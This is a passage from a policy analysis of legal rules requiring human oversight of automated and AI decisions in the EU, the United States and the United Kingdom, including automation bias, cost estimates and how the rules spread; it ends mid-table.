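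The Commission's own explanation of why AI needs regulation gives a reason to doubt that human oversight would work. It described "black box" systems, a term it said reflects "the limited ability of even most advanced experts to monitor an AI system". If experts struggle, a human resources manager with a day's training will struggle more. The Commission could answer that the law's rules on documentation and transparency would make monitoring easier, which is a reasonable hope but also needed evidence.

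Renda and colleagues report that some respondents to the Commission's consultation thought human oversight could be harmful where a system must react very quickly, for example to avoid an accident, and that human intervention could make some outputs less accurate. The Commission did not address either objection when it explained why it chose the requirement.

Nor did the Commission compare oversight with other safeguards. It considered five main options:

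- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI;
- separate laws for particular uses;
- one binding law for high-risk systems;
- the same law with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, which it chose;
- one binding law for all AI.

The label and all three versions of the general law contained the same five requirements, and the separate laws could have contained similar ones. The options therefore differed in who would have to comply and how authorities would check, but hardly at all in what the requirements were. A useful comparison would have been how much harm a euro prevents when spent on an overseer, on testing the system or on hearing appeals. The expert group's remark about testing and oversight hinted at this comparison.

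The Commission did cite human oversight, an untested safeguard, as one reason not to ban some AI systems. More than 60 campaign groups had asked the EU to prohibit certain systems, and the Commission considered bans on AI for predictive policing, the allocation of social security benefits, migration control and individual risk assessments in criminal law. It rejected these bans partly on the grounds that the new requirements would ensure that such systems were accurate, transparent, non-discriminatory and "subjected to meaningful human oversight". Green observed that human discretion was used in much the same way to justify American risk scores.

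The Commission's proposed indicators of the law's success include serious incidents, withdrawals of systems from the market, investment and public trust. These would not show how well human oversight works. A rise in incidents might reveal a problem, but not whether overseers had missed errors or had never had a chance to catch them. To tell the difference, authorities would need to know how often overseers overrode the system and how often they were right to do so.

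### What an overseer costs

The Commission estimated that oversight would cost €7,764 for each system. Renda and colleagues reached this figure by adding €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's working year, €500 for extra software, and €864 for 27 hours of administrative work, including eight hours on staff training. They acknowledged that they had to assume a great deal, because they did not know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems.

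The estimate implies an overseer who supervises the system rather than reviewing every case. At the study's rate of €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours a year. An agency that used the system on 10,000 benefit claims a year could therefore spend an average of 72 seconds on each. That might be enough for a supervisor to watch the refusal rate and sample a few files, but not for a caseworker to read every claim.

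The European Commission then left the cost of oversight out of its totals because users bear that cost, not suppliers. Elsewhere in the same document, the Commission wrote that it makes no economic difference whether an obligation falls on users or suppliers, since developers pass their costs on. The omission matters because the other requirements would cost suppliers only about €6,000 to €7,000 per system, less than the cost of the overseer alone.

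Including human oversight would have roughly doubled the Commission's estimate of what the requirements would cost. Its upper forecast of €65 billion of AI investment in 2025 would pay for about 382,000 systems at its assumed price of €170,000. If 5 to 15 per cent of them were high-risk, as it supposed, oversight at €7,764 each would cost between about €150 million and €450 million. The Commission put the cost of the other requirements at €100 million to €500 million. This rough calculation assumes that each system has one user and that nobody already employs an overseer. The cost would be higher if several agencies used the same system, and existing supervision would lower it.

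### Two readings of the automation-bias clause

It is unusual for a statute to name a psychological bias, and the clause supports opposite conclusions about how its drafters treated research.

On the favourable reading, the Act's drafters absorbed the research on automation bias. They used the researchers' term, defined it correctly, and singled out systems that give people information or recommendations, where deference is an obvious danger. They treated oversight as a backstop rather than relying on it alone. The final text also requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, which partly meets the conditions under which people have caught errors.

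The less favourable reading is that the drafters saw a defect in human oversight and prescribed it anyway. The clause requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system, and awareness may not help much. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in a review Green relies on, concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that training people about the bias reduced how often they followed bad advice, but not how often they missed problems because the system had failed to raise an alarm. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. This is a bad sign for the biometric check, although the Act requires its two checkers to work separately.

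The impact assessment makes the second reading more persuasive for the 2021 proposal. Drafters who had taken the research seriously would probably have mentioned it when they explained why oversight was necessary, or asked whether a warning is enough. That reading is less persuasive for the 2024 text, because a legislature that was learning from the evidence would make competence and training a legal duty. But the 2021 recital already contained the phrase, so the negotiators may only have given legal force to an existing idea. The clause shows that the drafters knew about automation bias, but not that they had found a way to overcome it.

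### The delay of 2026

Most of the Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the change in November 2025 and that it took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation.

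The official reasons concerned the burden on companies. The regulation's full title includes the word "simplification". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release about the vote, gives the purposes as preventing legal uncertainty and helping companies comply. Members approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Commission had originally wanted the start of the duties to depend on whether the supporting material was ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final text sets fixed dates. In 2021 the Commission had expected that many of the technical standards explaining how to comply would be available within three or four years.

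These reasons concern cost and competitiveness more than evidence about overseers. By the time the EU postponed the duties, its own Joint Research Centre had found that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by a biased system in hiring and lending decisions. Parliament's stated reasons do not mention that finding. This counts only modestly against the idea that the EU adjusts its oversight rule as evidence arrives, because a delay does not commit the EU to keeping the rule as it is, and officials can still use the research when they write guidance.

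The delay also means that no company has yet had to comply with Article 14. Any country that copied it before December 2027 would have no record of how the rule works in practice.

### Whether other countries copied the Act

The EU hoped others would copy its AI rules. In its impact assessment, the European Commission wrote that common action would help the EU shape global rules, and that if the law succeeded, trustworthy AI made in the EU "would become the world reference standard".

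In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the Act would spread through both company practice and foreign legislation. They thought the first route especially likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They also expected the Act to be influential as the first detailed attempt to turn "trustworthy AI" into legal requirements. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), the political scientist Ben Crum questions whether the Act will set a world standard in this way and suggests that it may work better as an experiment from which others can learn. Commentators at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, have also doubted that the rest of the world will follow the EU.

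The Commission's evidence on whether companies will apply EU rules worldwide is mixed. By its figures, the EU accounts for about a fifth of the world AI market, which few large suppliers would abandon. But the Commission also noted that many AI applications are made to order, and a firm that already builds a different system for each customer saves little by giving a bank in Texas the controls it built for a bank in Milan. Because of the postponement, firms do not yet have to comply with Article 14, so the prediction that they will extend its requirements to the rest of the world is still untested.

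South Korea offers a better test of the prediction about legislation. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a few months after the EU's Act became law. Like the EU's Act, it singles out a class of more dangerous systems, which it calls "high-impact". Article 34 requires companies that provide these systems to manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, keep documents, and arrange for people to manage and supervise the systems.

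The Korean list resembles the European one, but its oversight clause is only a few words long. The clause does not mention automation bias, a stop button, a power to override or a two-person check, and the statute leaves the details to a presidential decree. If the Korean drafters worked from the European text, they took the general plan and left out nearly everything distinctive about Article 14. A clause this short could as easily have come from international principles or an official's common sense. Japan's 2025 AI law has no comparable duty, so not every country that follows European policy closely has felt obliged to adopt one.

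South Korea could not have learned from the results of the European rules, because its law took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the corresponding European duties will. The South Korean government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even so, South Korea may produce the first evidence about how such a rule works, and the EU could learn from the country that supposedly followed it.

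### Applying the five checks

The wording of Article 14 comes from the EU's own expert group and shows little sign of borrowing from a foreign statute. The group's 2019 text included the stop button and the power not to use a system. South Korea's clause shares the idea of oversight but little of the language.

The drafters knew about rules elsewhere. The European Commission described Canada's directive and initiatives in several other countries, and Renda and colleagues surveyed frameworks in countries including Australia and Singapore. Singapore's voluntary guidance asks companies to decide how much human involvement a decision needs. Their summary describes what the frameworks contain but includes no results from using them. Most were very new, so there may have been few results to report. The EU's timing is therefore consistent with wanting to act early, but it is weak evidence of whether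 the EU would have waited for results if any had been expected soon.

Of the Commission's stated reasons, compatibility with trade partners' principles comes closest to imitation, but the Commission presented it as an advantage of requirements it had already taken from the Guidelines. It also rejected some of the expert group's ideas, such as environmental well-being, as too vague for a law. This suggests that it judged independently what a legislator can enforce, though it did not ask whether overseers would succeed.

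Article 14 is best explained as the EU's own response to a danger it foresaw, which it based on its experts' principles and hoped to export. It is more than a copy of someone else's rule, and the agreement of 52 experts and most of the consultation's respondents gives it some support. But they mainly agreed on what AI systems should allow people to do. The Commission offered no evidence of its own on whether people will do it well, and the rule has not yet produced any.

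## Federal and state rules in the United States

American courts, the Defense Department, the White House budget office and several states have each written rules that keep a person involved in automated decisions. None of them needed the EU's approval, and Congress has never passed a general privacy law like the GDPR, so the United States is a good place to look for independent responses. There are a few, but American rule-writers also copied a great deal, mostly from other Americans.

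### Judges and commanders

The Indiana Supreme Court considered the use of risk scores in sentencing in *Malenchik v. State* (2010). Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property, and the judge who sentenced him mentioned his results on two questionnaires, one estimating his risk of reoffending and the other screening for addiction. The supreme court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may not lengthen a sentence because of a high score, but may use the score to decide how the offender serves it, such as whether to suspend part of the sentence and what to require during probation. The court expected scores to supplement a judge's own evaluation, not replace it.

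Wisconsin's supreme court reached a similar result in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected that he could not properly challenge the COMPAS risk score used in his sentencing because the software's vendor kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores on two main conditions. The score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn the judge about its weaknesses, including that its method is secret and that studies suggest it may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

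Neither court took this position from Europe. France's 1978 law, on its plain wording, forbids courts to use computer profiles in this way, and the American judges were applying their own law on sentencing and due process. But the two decisions were not independent, because the Wisconsin court cited *Malenchik*. It is fairer to count them as one domestic idea that a second court examined, accepted and added safeguards to. Both courts assumed that judges who keep their discretion will use it well. Later evidence from Kentucky gives that assumption little support, because judges there overrode scores more harshly for black defendants.

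Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It was the first policy on such weapons that any government had announced. The American military had its own accidents to consider. In Iraq in 2003, highly automated Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. In addition to human judgment, the directive accordingly requires realistic testing, operator training, and approval by senior officials before the department develops or fields certain weapons.

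The word "appropriate" can be read broadly, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It mainly requires designers to build weapons that people can supervise. Article 14 of the EU AI Act takes the same approach to civilian systems. But the European Commission proposed it nine years later, for a law that excludes military uses, and took its wording from the EU's own expert group. The two authorities probably arrived independently at the same answer to the same problem, a machine that acts faster than its supervisor can.

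### One duty under two presidents

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supervises federal agencies on the president's behalf. Its memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, was issued in March 2024 under President Biden and required agencies to provide human oversight of AI that affects people's rights or safety. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. Its title reflects the change in priorities, but the new memorandum keeps the oversight requirement.

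| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Agencies must identify decisions that AI may not make without additional human oversight | Agencies must ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Operator training | Must address automation bias | Must cover interpreting the output and managing risks |
| Appeals | Human consideration where practicable; some other form of human oversight where no appeal is possible | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
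| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required, with exceptions | Not among the minimum practices |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilot programmes, and only when possible |
| Deadline for agencies | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Neither memorandum covers national security systems or binds the intelligence agencies' use of AI on these points. Both let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

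The 2025 version is weaker in most respects. An agency no longer has to list the decisions that AI may not make alone, which was the most concrete part of the duty. A person whose benefits a system has cut can still ask for human review, but might not learn that an AI was involved. The duty is broader in one way, since agencies must now provide suitable oversight for every high-impact use, not just for the decisions they have identified.

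### What sets off the duty

The memoranda apply their safeguards to decisions with serious effects, which they describe in terms close to those of European privacy law. Colorado used similar terms in its 2024 AI Act.

| Rule | Effect required | Part played by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "legal effects", or "similarly significantly affects" | The decision is solely automated |
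| M-24-10 (for effects on rights) | "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" | The output is a "principal basis" |
| M-25-21 | "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" | The output is a "principal basis" |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | "material legal or similarly significant effect" | The AI makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" |

The phrase "similarly significant" is unusual enough to suggest a common source, most likely the GDPR. But OMB's drafters could have found it in state law. Virginia's 2021 privacy law gives people a right to opt out of profiling for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". Other states followed, and by 2024 the phrase was in common use in the United States. The 2025 memorandum drops "similarly", probably because an editor thought the word unnecessary. Its wording therefore happens to be closer to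 the EU's 1995 directive than to the GDPR.

The third column matters more than the second. Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, whereas OMB considers how far a decision depends on the AI, so having a human sign off does not exempt a system. In 2025 OMB stated explicitly that a use may be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Wherever OMB got its phrase about effects, it did not copy "solely", the weakest word in the European rule.

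But "principal basis" has its own weakness. OMB acknowledges in a footnote that an agency can use AI in a sensitive area without meeting the definition if the output is not actually a principal basis for the agency's actions. A benefits agency that scores claims for fraud could therefore argue that the duty does not apply because it tells caseworkers to treat the score as one consideration among several. If the caseworkers follow the score 98 times in 100, it has become the principal basis regardless of their instructions, but nobody will know unless the agency counts how often they follow it.

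### The reasons OMB gave

OMB published a draft of the 2024 memorandum for comment and received 208 submissions in just under five weeks. Its reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), is unusually useful because officials had to explain which suggestions they rejected.

Some commenters wanted tiers of risk like those in the EU's AI Act. OMB declined and called its method "a more streamlined approach". Others wanted OMB to incorporate the OECD's principles on AI and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute. OMB replied that agencies could add good practices from such bodies to the minimum it set. It also declined to ban any use, including predictive policing and emotion recognition, saying the memorandum already required agencies to manage the risks. The European Commission had used much the same argument against some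 of the bans that campaigners wanted, but it proposed others. The final AI Act prohibits some uses of both predictive policing and emotion recognition.

OMB therefore knew the best-known foreign model and rejected its central feature. This is fairly strong evidence that it was not imitating the AI Act, but weaker evidence of learning. When OMB defended its requirements on training data, it wrote that research had shown that flawed data affects performance. It offered no such finding about human overseers when it discussed its risk-management practices, although the memorandum defines automation bias and requires agencies to train people against it. Like Article 14's drafters, OMB's officials named the problem and prescribed training without asking whether it works.

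One clause of the 2024 memorandum allowed for the possibility that the human is the worse judge. A chief AI officer could deny people a human alternative by showing that it would be less fair, for example because it would disadvantage protected groups. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exception. The clause fits Jones's account of an American tradition that treats automation as a remedy for human prejudice, and it suggests that OMB reasoned independently.

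Much of the remaining text came from the same administration. In 2022 the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles recommending that people be able to opt out of automated systems "in favor of a human alternative" and have access to a "fallback and escalation process" when something goes wrong. M-24-10 required agencies to offer the same opt-out, in the same words, together with a "fallback and escalation system". The two documents should therefore be counted as a single official endorsement of human oversight.

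### Why the duty survived

In an order of 23 January 2025, Trump promised to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and OMB published its new memorandum 70 days later. The text shows signs of haste. The 2025 sentence requiring training for operators has 25 different words, 23 of which were in the 2024 sentence. The main oversight paragraph in both versions ends with the same 18 words, about giving the AI a fail-safe that limits the risk of serious harm.

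The best clue to imitation is a footnote that OMB kept after changing the rule it explained. In 2024, OMB required agencies to provide a fail-safe where a human could not practicably intervene in time. A three-sentence footnote explained why intervention might be impracticable, giving the example of a safety mechanism that has to act at once. In 2025, OMB instead required a fail-safe "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". It kept the footnote word for word, although the sentence it was attached to no longer mentioned human intervention. This suggests that the 2025 drafters worked from the 2024 text, even though the new administration had come to office promising to undo its predecessor's policy.

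Inertia is only part of the explanation. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and agencies must publish plans for complying with it every two years until 2036. The Act explains why there is a memorandum, but not why the memorandum includes oversight. In his December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, which both memoranda cite, Trump had already told agencies to define human roles and responsibilities clearly, so keeping the duty did not mean conceding anything to Biden.

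Oversight also suited an administration that wanted agencies to use more AI. OMB placed the duty in a section called "Fostering public trust in Federal use of AI" and described good governance as a way to speed up adoption. The cuts are consistent with this. OMB removed the requirements to offer a human alternative, which takes staff, and to tell people that an AI contributed to a refusal, which invites appeals. It kept the general promise of human oversight, which takes an agency little effort if nobody specifies how close that oversight must be.

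The removal of the reference to automation bias is harder to excuse. Research on the problem had grown since 2024, and the reference would have been easy to keep. OMB gave no reason for dropping it. The editors may have been shortening the text, since operators must still learn to interpret the output. But a government revising its rule in response to evidence would have strengthened the reference.

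### Colorado's act and California's regulations

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in consequential decisions in May 2024. The law covers systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance, and mainly aims to prevent discrimination. A company that uses AI to reach a decision against someone must offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. A rejected job applicant could therefore have a person review the application, but the law does not require anyone to review it before the rejection.

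Governor Jared Polis signed the act with misgivings and asked legislators to improve it. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow another attempt. Its 2024 text is therefore good evidence of what Colorado's legislators wanted that year, but not of what employers must do now.

Colorado's older rules, issued under its privacy law and in effect since July 2023, have been less contentious and are better drafted on human oversight. They divide automated decisions into three grades: those with no human involvement, those a human reviews without meaningful consideration, and those in which a human meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change the outcome. People can opt out of the first two, so a company cannot avoid opt-outs by having a clerk approve every output unread. A company may refuse an opt-out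 from the third if it explains how the process works.

California has gone about it differently. Its privacy agency, acting under a law that voters approved in 2020, issued regulations on automated decision-making technology that took effect in January 2026. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on significant decisions, which include those about credit, housing, education, work and health care. The regulations apply when technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business avoids them if a person is properly involved, which means that the person must:

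- know how to interpret and use the output;
- analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

These conditions closely match guidance that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, which called for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. California's officials had very likely read that guidance, since they were writing rules under a privacy statute that lawyers often compare with the GDPR, but the similarity doesn't prove that they worked from it.

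California's definition is better than the word "solely" alone, and it matches much of what the Allegheny County study suggests a good overseer needs. An earlier draft had covered technology that merely helped a person decide, but the agency narrowed it after businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom objected. A bank can now avoid the duties by having a competent loan officer review its scoring system's output, and it does not have to show that the officer catches any errors.

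State legislators wanted to go further for employees. In September 2025 they passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Rules on Firing, Disciplining Workers Passed in California* (2025) reported. Newsom vetoed it, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. PYMNTS reports that a 2026 bill, SB 947, would also require a human to review the decision and find supporting evidence for it, such as a manager's evaluation or an interview with a witness. Without that evidence, the employer would have to discard the AI's recommendation.

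This proposal deserves more attention than it is likely to get. Most oversight rules let the reviewer overrule the machine but provide no other source of information. Someone who has to interview a witness before firing an employee has a real chance of discovering that the software is wrong, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did when they opened the original records. The proposal would also slow down automated firing, which may be why employers dislike it.

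### Legislators, companies and model bills

Colorado's act closely follows a bill by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator. Maroney led a working group on AI for legislators from dozens of states, with help from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's act, took part. Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's bill in 2024, but it stalled in the House, so Colorado became the first state to enact the approach. Legislators in the group had plenty of contact with one another, but they had no results to discuss because no state had yet tried the rule.

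Companies also supply draft bills. Workday, a large seller of human resources software, promoted its own model AI bill in multiple states, and The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found matching text in several state bills. The article compares this to Amazon's earlier work on privacy legislation, which became a model for several states. Workday sells tools that help employers make decisions about workers, so it has an obvious interest in how a law defines human involvement. If minimal involvement is enough to exempt a tool, the law may not cover most of a vendor's products. Trade unions have responded with model legislation of their own. The Communications Workers of America's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) includes the "Workday Bills" in a list of bad legislation and offers legislators a different text to borrow.

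Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, collected 1,804 American bills, 240 from Congress and the rest from the states, and searched them for language copied from three templates. One template came from Workday, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model laws. They split each text into sentences, ignored those of fewer than ten words, and scored each pair by the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into the other. They counted a bill as "highly similar" if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80 per cent or better.

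| Template | Similar bills in Congress | Similar bills in the states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Workday | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4 per cent, matched a template. The clearest case is a bill in Congress, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but omits its title on data security. The borrowing was open, and the Lawyers' Committee endorsed the bill, as did the American Civil Liberties Union, whose staff helped to write the study.

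The low total may understate how often American legislators copy. Pham and colleagues searched for only three templates, so they would miss a bill copied from another state's unless both resembled a template. They also counted only bills with at least ten matching sentences, which excluded Connecticut's, although The Record had listed it as matching Workday's text. Some matches in long bills may have been lost because the researchers cut every bill of more than 5,000 words to the passages around certain keywords, keeping less than a quarter of the text on average. The counts also cover whole bills, so they don't show whether the rules on human review match. Two bills could share ten sentences of definitions but differ completely on human review, or share only the sentence that requires it.

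The number of bills similar to Workday's text fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition to the template may have contributed. If so, legislators were responding to who had written the text, which is a sensible concern but is not evidence of whether its safeguards work.

### What schools copied

Official guidance on AI in schools provides much more evidence of copying than bills do, because states publish guidance quickly and without the bargaining that changes a bill. Memon and colleagues examined guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Wyoming's guidance reproduces a template from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative, word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template. Across the documents, the researchers found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical shared sentences.

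The first number exaggerates the amount of shared text because the phrases overlap. A copied passage of *n* words contains *n* − 9 different ten-word phrases, so one copied paragraph of 100 words adds 91 to the count. About 69 such paragraphs would account for the total. Some of the shared phrases may be quotations from federal law, which nearly every state has to mention. Even so, 69 paragraphs is a lot of common text for education departments that were supposedly working independently.

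Twenty-eight of the 36 jurisdictions cite TeachAI, and 21 cite at least one other state. States cite one another 61 times, but they acknowledge taking something specific in only eight of those citations, and most of the rest are entries in reference lists. Comparing the wording therefore reveals copying that the citations do not show. States in the same region were no more likely to rely on the same sources than states far apart, and their priorities showed no clear partisan pattern. A few early publishers and national organisations had more influence than neighbouring states or party politics.

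Human oversight recommendations spread this way too. Washington State's guidance recommends a "Human-AI-Human" model, in which a student or teacher starts with their own question, uses AI, and then checks and reworks the result. North Carolina and Ohio built on it. Memon and colleagues did not record which states recommend human oversight, so their study doesn't show how far the model spread, and the lead author had helped write Washington's guidance. The model is also an appealing slogan that any teacher could quickly understand. It may still be good advice, but the recommendations from North Carolina and Ohio add little evidence for it beyond Washington's.

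### The federal and state records compared

On the five checks, the federal government has a mixed record. The courts and the Defense Department responded to American problems, and the timing, reasons and wording of their rules are all consistent with that. OMB's memoranda contain a phrase that probably came from Europe, but OMB designed the rule around it itself. The best evidence of its independent judgement is its published reasons for rejecting the EU's tiers. The contacts on record are public comments, which it answered point by point. OMB did much worse on evidence. It adopted the oversight duty without citing any test of overseers, and when it revised the duty a year later, it removed the one reference to how overseers fail. The Trump memorandum is largely an edited copy of the Biden one, so their agreement is weak evidence of consensus across parties.

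State rules show more copying and more variety. The drafters knew one another, shared templates and acted before anyone had results, which suggests imitation, or at least a common project. California, New York and Illinois have openly coordinated in a similar way on their laws for developers of the most powerful AI models, and New York's governor presented her state's law as building on California's. But the states have not settled on one text for human review. Colorado's AI Act offers it after a decision, California's regulations reward companies for providing it beforehand, and Colorado's privacy rules grade its quality. These three arrangements differ too much for the drafters to have been only copying.

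The states' later changes are weak evidence of whether oversight rules work. Colorado delayed its act and California narrowed its regulations mostly because of cost and pressure from business. In December 2025 Trump added federal pressure by signing an order that criticised Colorado's act and directed officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. The federal government once used highway money in the same way to make states raise their drinking ages. If more states now weaken or abandon their oversight rules, that will be no better evidence of whether the rules work than a rush to adopt them would have been.

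## The United Kingdom's rewriting of the rule it inherited

Brexit created something close to a natural experiment, because it let researchers see whether Britain would keep a limit on automated decisions once EU law no longer required it. Britain's first data protection act, passed in 1984, had no such limit, and Britain adopted one only because the EU's 1995 directive required it. As a member state, Britain later had to apply Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. After the Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020, Parliament could keep the article, change it or repeal it.

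The experiment is imperfect because British companies had already paid to comply with the GDPR, and the EU could still withdraw the adequacy decision that lets personal data flow freely to Britain. Ministers therefore had reasons to keep the rule, whatever they thought of it.

### The proposal to remove Article 22

In 2021 Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked three Conservative members of parliament how Britain might use its new freedom from EU regulation. Their group, the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform (2021), recommended removing Article 22 or, if that was too radical, at least ending the requirement for human review.

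The taskforce's first reason was cost, since a company that automates a routine decision must also keep a manual process for people who opt out. It also argued that Article 22 often prevents automated decisions that would be better than human ones. Its third reason was that the article does not apply when a person meaningfully reviews the output, even though in many such cases the output "may well be wrong, not explainable or biased".

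That last point is close to what experimenters have found, but the taskforce cited no study of reviewers to support it. It did cite a 2018 study that found a machine-learning system recognised skin cancer more reliably than dermatologists, but that study, like Microsoft's later one, did not test doctors overseeing the system. The taskforce's conclusion also doesn't follow. If reviewed decisions are often wrong, a legislator could just as well extend protection to them. The taskforce went some way towards this by proposing that all automated profiling meet a test of legitimate or public interest.

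The government was more cautious. Its consultation paper *Data: a new direction*, published in September 2021, asked for views on removing Article 22 without endorsing the idea. Ministers worried that organisations were adding "token human oversight" to escape the article, and that a person's involvement might be superficial or "substantially biased by the verdict of the algorithm", a problem known as automation bias. They also warned that human review might become impracticable as automated decisions multiplied. They admitted that evidence on how practitioners deal with Article 22 "is slim", and asked the public for more before proposing anything. Neither the European Commission nor the American budget office had been so frank about its own oversight rule.

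The consultation paper included some evidence from practice. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had found that recruiters did not know how to arrange human review when they screened thousands of candidates, and rarely followed the official guidance on it.

In another example, from the pandemic, an algorithm called QCOVID used health records to identify about 1.5 million people at high risk from COVID-19, who were automatically added to a list for shielding and early vaccination. The National Health Service concluded that this was not a solely automated decision, because general practitioners could meaningfully review the additions, and the health department sent them letters reminding them to do so. The government presented this as a case of legal uncertainty, but it also shows how little the old wording required. Doctors were competent to disagree with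 the algorithm, but it is unclear whether they looked at each name, and the government gave no figure for how many they removed.

### What the consultation changed

The UK government (2022) published its response the following June. It had received 2,924 submissions, and the "vast majority" of those who answered the question about removing Article 22 opposed it. They called human review a key safeguard, and some thought removal would harm Britain's reputation as a trustworthy place to make automated decisions. The government dropped the idea and said it would instead turn Article 22 from a general prohibition into a right to specific safeguards.

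Ministers had asked for evidence but mostly reported opinions. Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity that works on government use of algorithms, had raised automation bias and rubber-stamping in its submission. In its discussion of Article 22, the government acknowledged confusion about how much human involvement the law required, but reported no findings on how well reviewers perform. A government that drops a proposal because most respondents object is still listening, but it learns much more about whether people want the safeguard than about whether the safeguard catches errors.

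Ministers then introduced a bill in July 2022 and replaced it in March 2023 with a second, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. They officially justified the bills mainly on economic grounds. The impact assessment for the UK government's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* put the benefits of the whole package at £5.9 billion, and the UK government (2023) gave almost the same figure for the second bill. The benefits included savings on compliance, especially for companies that do research or use AI.

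The Labour government elected in July 2024 introduced its own bill that October and kept the Conservatives' main design for automated decisions. The bill became law on 19 June 2025. According to Solicitors Journal's *Exploring the Data (Use and Access) Act*, the government's stated aims were simpler rules, innovation and responsible data-sharing with high standards of protection. As with the Biden and Trump memoranda, the parties' agreement is weak evidence, because Labour inherited a draft from the Conservatives.

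### How Articles 22A to 22D work

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with four new articles. Ministers could make regulations under them from the day the Act became law, and the rest took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change does not apply retroactively.

Article 22A defines the decisions the rules cover. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). At least on paper, having a clerk approve every refusal unread therefore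 no longer exempts those decisions from the rules.

Article 22B still restricts significant decisions made by machine alone. Organisations may use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, in these decisions only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bars organisations from automating significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of approved purposes for which they need not weigh the effect on the individual.

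Article 22C requires safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision by machine alone. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it, provide human intervention on request and let them challenge it.

Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, that specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement and add to the safeguards. A minister could use this power to tighten the definition as researchers learn more about overseers, or to declare that a cursory check is meaningful.

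| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The text does not define "solely" | A decision is solely automated without *meaningful* involvement |
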